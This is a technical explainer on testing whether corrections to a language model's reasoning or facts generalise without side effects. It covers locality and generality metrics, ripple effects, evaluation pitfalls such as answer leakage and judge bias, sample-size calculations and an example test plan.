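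The last row needs questions close to the error as well as unrelated ones. For the coat that goes up in price, 80 × 1.20 = 96 is correct. A model that had learned to divide whenever a question included a percentage would pass the first four tests and get this one wrong.

In research on editing facts in model weights, *generality* means that an edit works on other cases of the same kind, and *locality* means that it leaves everything else alone. *Reforming the Mechanism* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies both ideas to reasoning errors. In one of its examples, a model knows that a brain aneurysm will show up on a scan as bleeding or swelling, but concludes that a patient with no bleeding has no aneurysm. An edit should correct this faulty inference in any subject area without harming other kinds of inference.

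Let $f$ be the model before the correction and $f'$ the model after it. Let $S$ be a set of new questions that need the corrected kind of reasoning, with right answers $y(x)$, and let $C$ be questions of other kinds that the model already answered correctly. In simplified form,

$$\text{generality} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\mathbb{1}[f'(x) = y(x)], \qquad \text{locality} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\mathbb{1}[f'(x) = f(x)],$$

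where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the equation in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Lei and colleagues edited a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by training it on the right verdict for a logic problem (true, false or undetermined), without correcting any written reasoning. These are their results on the easiest of three levels:

| Method | Generality (%) | Locality (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 60.7 | – |
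| LoRA (trains a small set of added weights) | 63.8 | 84.9 |
| BIMT (separates the model's circuits, then LoRA) | 72.2 | 61.5 |
| REdit (the paper's method) | 74.1 | 94.3 |

A generality score of 63.8% is only a small improvement, because the unedited model scored 60.7%. BIMT scored almost as high as REdit on generality, but it broke more than a third of the answers it should have preserved. Lei and colleagues also found that a higher learning rate improved generality and reduced locality, so a tester should report both scores for the same version of the model.

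Answer keys can give a misleading measure of locality. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) sampled 2,000 questions from a standard locality test and found that an unedited Llama 3 model's answers matched the key on only about 33% of them. An edit can't break an answer that was already wrong, so the other questions are of little use for detecting lost knowledge. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's behaviour before and after the edit. If the model samples its answers at random, some will change even without an edit, so the tester should also run the uncorrected model twice and count how many answers differ.

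### Whether the consequences follow

A correction may also need to change answers that depend on it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, called these changes ripple effects. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model should change its answer about the professions of Prince's siblings but still name his existing sister and the same mother. Across six such tests, methods that edited the weights had average scores between 38% and 66%. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked best.

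Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested edited models on questions that combine several facts, such as who the British prime minister is married to after an edit changes who holds the office. The older model GPT-J, edited with the ROME method, recalled 88.3% of the edited facts but answered only 7.4% of the combined questions correctly. Before editing, it had answered 40.5% correctly. Prompting the edited model to reason step by step raised its score to 19.9%.

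For the discount error, a comparable test would be to ask what three coats cost before the sale. A wrong answer could come from the corrected step or from the multiplication by three, so the tester should score the two steps separately. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) does this, with separate scores for the edited fact, the unedited fact and the combined question. *PokeMQA* (2023) uses a stricter rule to exclude lucky answers, counting a combined question as solved only if every intermediate answer is right.

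Ye, Yang and colleagues argued in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (October 2026) that the poor results on combined questions came partly from how researchers tested the models. Most tests gave the model an unfinished sentence and checked whether it continued directly with the final answer. But an edit only determines the model's answers about the edited fact, so it doesn't guarantee that the direct answer to a longer question will change. A model that reasons in steps can instead state the edited fact first and then combine it with another fact it has learned.

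Ye and colleagues therefore asked edited models the questions in an ordinary chat, with no instruction to reason step by step. One edit changed the location of a German railway station to Switzerland. When asked for the official languages of the station's country, the model placed the station in Switzerland and listed the four Swiss languages. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model edited with ROME scored 65.8 out of 100 on such questions, up from 6.4 before editing. Most answers got either full marks (56.7%) or zero (24.2%). Of the correct answers, 81.3% reached the result step by step.

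This is a good argument for letting the model write out its reasoning during a test, as it would for a user. It is weaker evidence of progress since 2023 because the models, questions and scoring all changed. Even a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored 49.6 in chat after the same kind of edit, which suggests the format and scoring account for much of the difference. The edits also changed facts rather than methods of reasoning.

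Locality was still poor. When tested on another fact about the same subject, the edited Qwen3.5 model gave the inserted answer a higher probability than the right one in 67% of cases, up from 6% before editing. Ye and colleagues measured this with the older sentence-completion tests, so it isn't clear how often the same errors would appear in chat.

### What to compare the edited chain with

Four groups help to separate the possible causes of a rise in accuracy:

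- *No correction.* This group does the job that resampling does for a single edited answer.
- *Corrected final answer only.* The model receives the coat question and "\$100". If this works as well as the edited chain, the corrected reasoning added nothing measurable.
- *A general instruction.* The model receives a sentence such as "To find the amount before a percentage change, divide." If this works as well, nobody needed to edit individual chains.
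- *The edited chain.* The model receives the question and the corrected reasoning.

The groups should get their corrections in the same way. If one group is trained on the edited chains and another gets the instruction in its prompt, a difference between the groups could come from the training rather than the content of the correction. Each group in a training experiment also needs several runs, since one run may do well by chance.

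### How a test can exaggerate the effect

*The edit contains the answer.* If the editor writes "80 ÷ 0.80 = 100", the model can pass the first two tests by copying the 100. Writing "\$80 is 80% of the original price" leaves the calculation to the model. New questions should also have answers that don't appear in the stored corrections.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that earlier studies often leaked the correct answer during testing by supplying it one token at a time. If the right answer was "Horacio Coppola", the model received "Horacio" before it had to produce the next part, even if it would have started with a different name. Those studies also cut off the output at the length of the right answer, which hid any false statements that followed. Reported success rates were around 96%, but under realistic conditions six editing methods averaged 38.5%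 on questions that a Llama 2 model had originally got wrong.

*The test questions are near-duplicates.* A question about a \$40 hat at 20% off is barely new to a model that has just seen the coat question. TeachMe's gains on unseen questions, for instance, depended partly on facts that had come up in training. A tester should group questions by template before dividing them, so that no template appears in both the corrections and the test. Lenient scoring can also exaggerate how far a correction reaches. Under MQuAKE's rule, a model needs to answer only one of three wordings correctly, so a model that gets each wording right 40% of the time, independently, would score $1 - 0.6^3 \approx 78\%$. Requiring all three makes more sense for a paraphrase test.

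*The judge favours one group.* Suppose an automatic judge accepts 98% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A group that is really 50% accurate will score 54%. If the judge accepts 20% of the wrong answers from the edited-chain group, perhaps because their reasoning looks tidier, that group will score 59%, five points higher with the same true accuracy.

Ye and colleagues compared their judge with human ratings on 100 outputs and found a correlation of 0.88 for use of the edited fact. This supports the judge's reliability overall, but it doesn't show that the judge was equally lenient with every group. People should check a sample from each group without knowing which group each output came from. Numerical answers don't need a judge, because a program can compare the final number with the right one.

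### How many questions to ask

Suppose the no-correction group answers about 50% of new questions correctly, and the tester wants to be able to detect a rise to 55%. With separate questions for each group, an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the test's *power*) and the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.55 \times 0.45}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

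questions. A slightly more exact formula gives 1,565, so roughly 1,570 is a sensible target. A rise from 50% to 60% would need only about 385 per group.

As with single edits, using the same questions for every group usually reduces the number of questions needed. If the correction turns 10% of answers from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong, the tester needs about $2.8^2 \times 0.15 / 0.05^2 \approx 470$ questions. If those rates are 20% and 15%, the net gain is still 5 percentage points, but the tester needs about 1,100 questions. The tester can estimate these rates with a small pilot.

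Near-duplicate questions make a test less informative than its size suggests. If each template produces $m$ questions whose results have correlation $\rho$, the test needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many questions as it would if they were independent. With five questions per template and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 3, so 1,570 questions provide about as much information as 520 independent ones.

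Measuring side effects also requires large samples. If none of 300 previously correct answers changes, the true rate of damage could still be as high as about 1%.

### An example plan

This plan tests corrections to the discount error that a person has made and software has stored in a memory. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the plan | Choice |
|---|---|
| Corrections | 40 discount questions. The editor replaces the faulty line with one such as "\$80 is 80% of the original price", and the software stores the chain up to that point. |
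| Groups | Nothing added; question and right answer; general instruction; question and edited chain. The same search decides when to add text to the prompt in the last three groups. |
| Same question | All 40, five times each in new conversations |
| Paraphrase | Three new wordings of each question, all of which must be right |
| New discount questions | 500, including 100 that need a further calculation |
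| Different subjects | 500 about populations, wages and other quantities, each from a different template |
| Answers that should stay the same | 300 questions about adding a percentage and 300 unrelated ones, all answered correctly beforehand |
| Scoring | A program checks the final number or a fixed answer. A person reads 50 chains from each group without knowing the group. |
| Main comparison | Edited chain against general instruction, on different subjects |
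| Repeat | After the memory has received 200 corrections of other errors |

The tester should choose the main comparison before seeing any results, because with six possible pairs of groups and several sets of questions, one difference will often look significant by chance. The 500 questions in the main test are enough to detect a five-point gain if the pilot suggests that about 15% of answers will differ between the two groups.

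The software should also record which entry it retrieved for each question. A question about a town's population shares few words with one about a coat, so the search may find nothing. Adding the stored text by hand to questions where the search fails would show whether the model could have used it.

The test is repeated because later corrections can undo earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to a model's weights in sequence, average success fell to about 10%. Adding corrections to a memory doesn't overwrite earlier ones in this way, but a larger memory is harder to search.

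If the edited chains work better than no correction but no better than the general instruction, the developer could store that one sentence instead of 40 edited chains. If the edited chains also cause errors on problems about adding a percentage, the developer needs to specify in the stored text when to divide.
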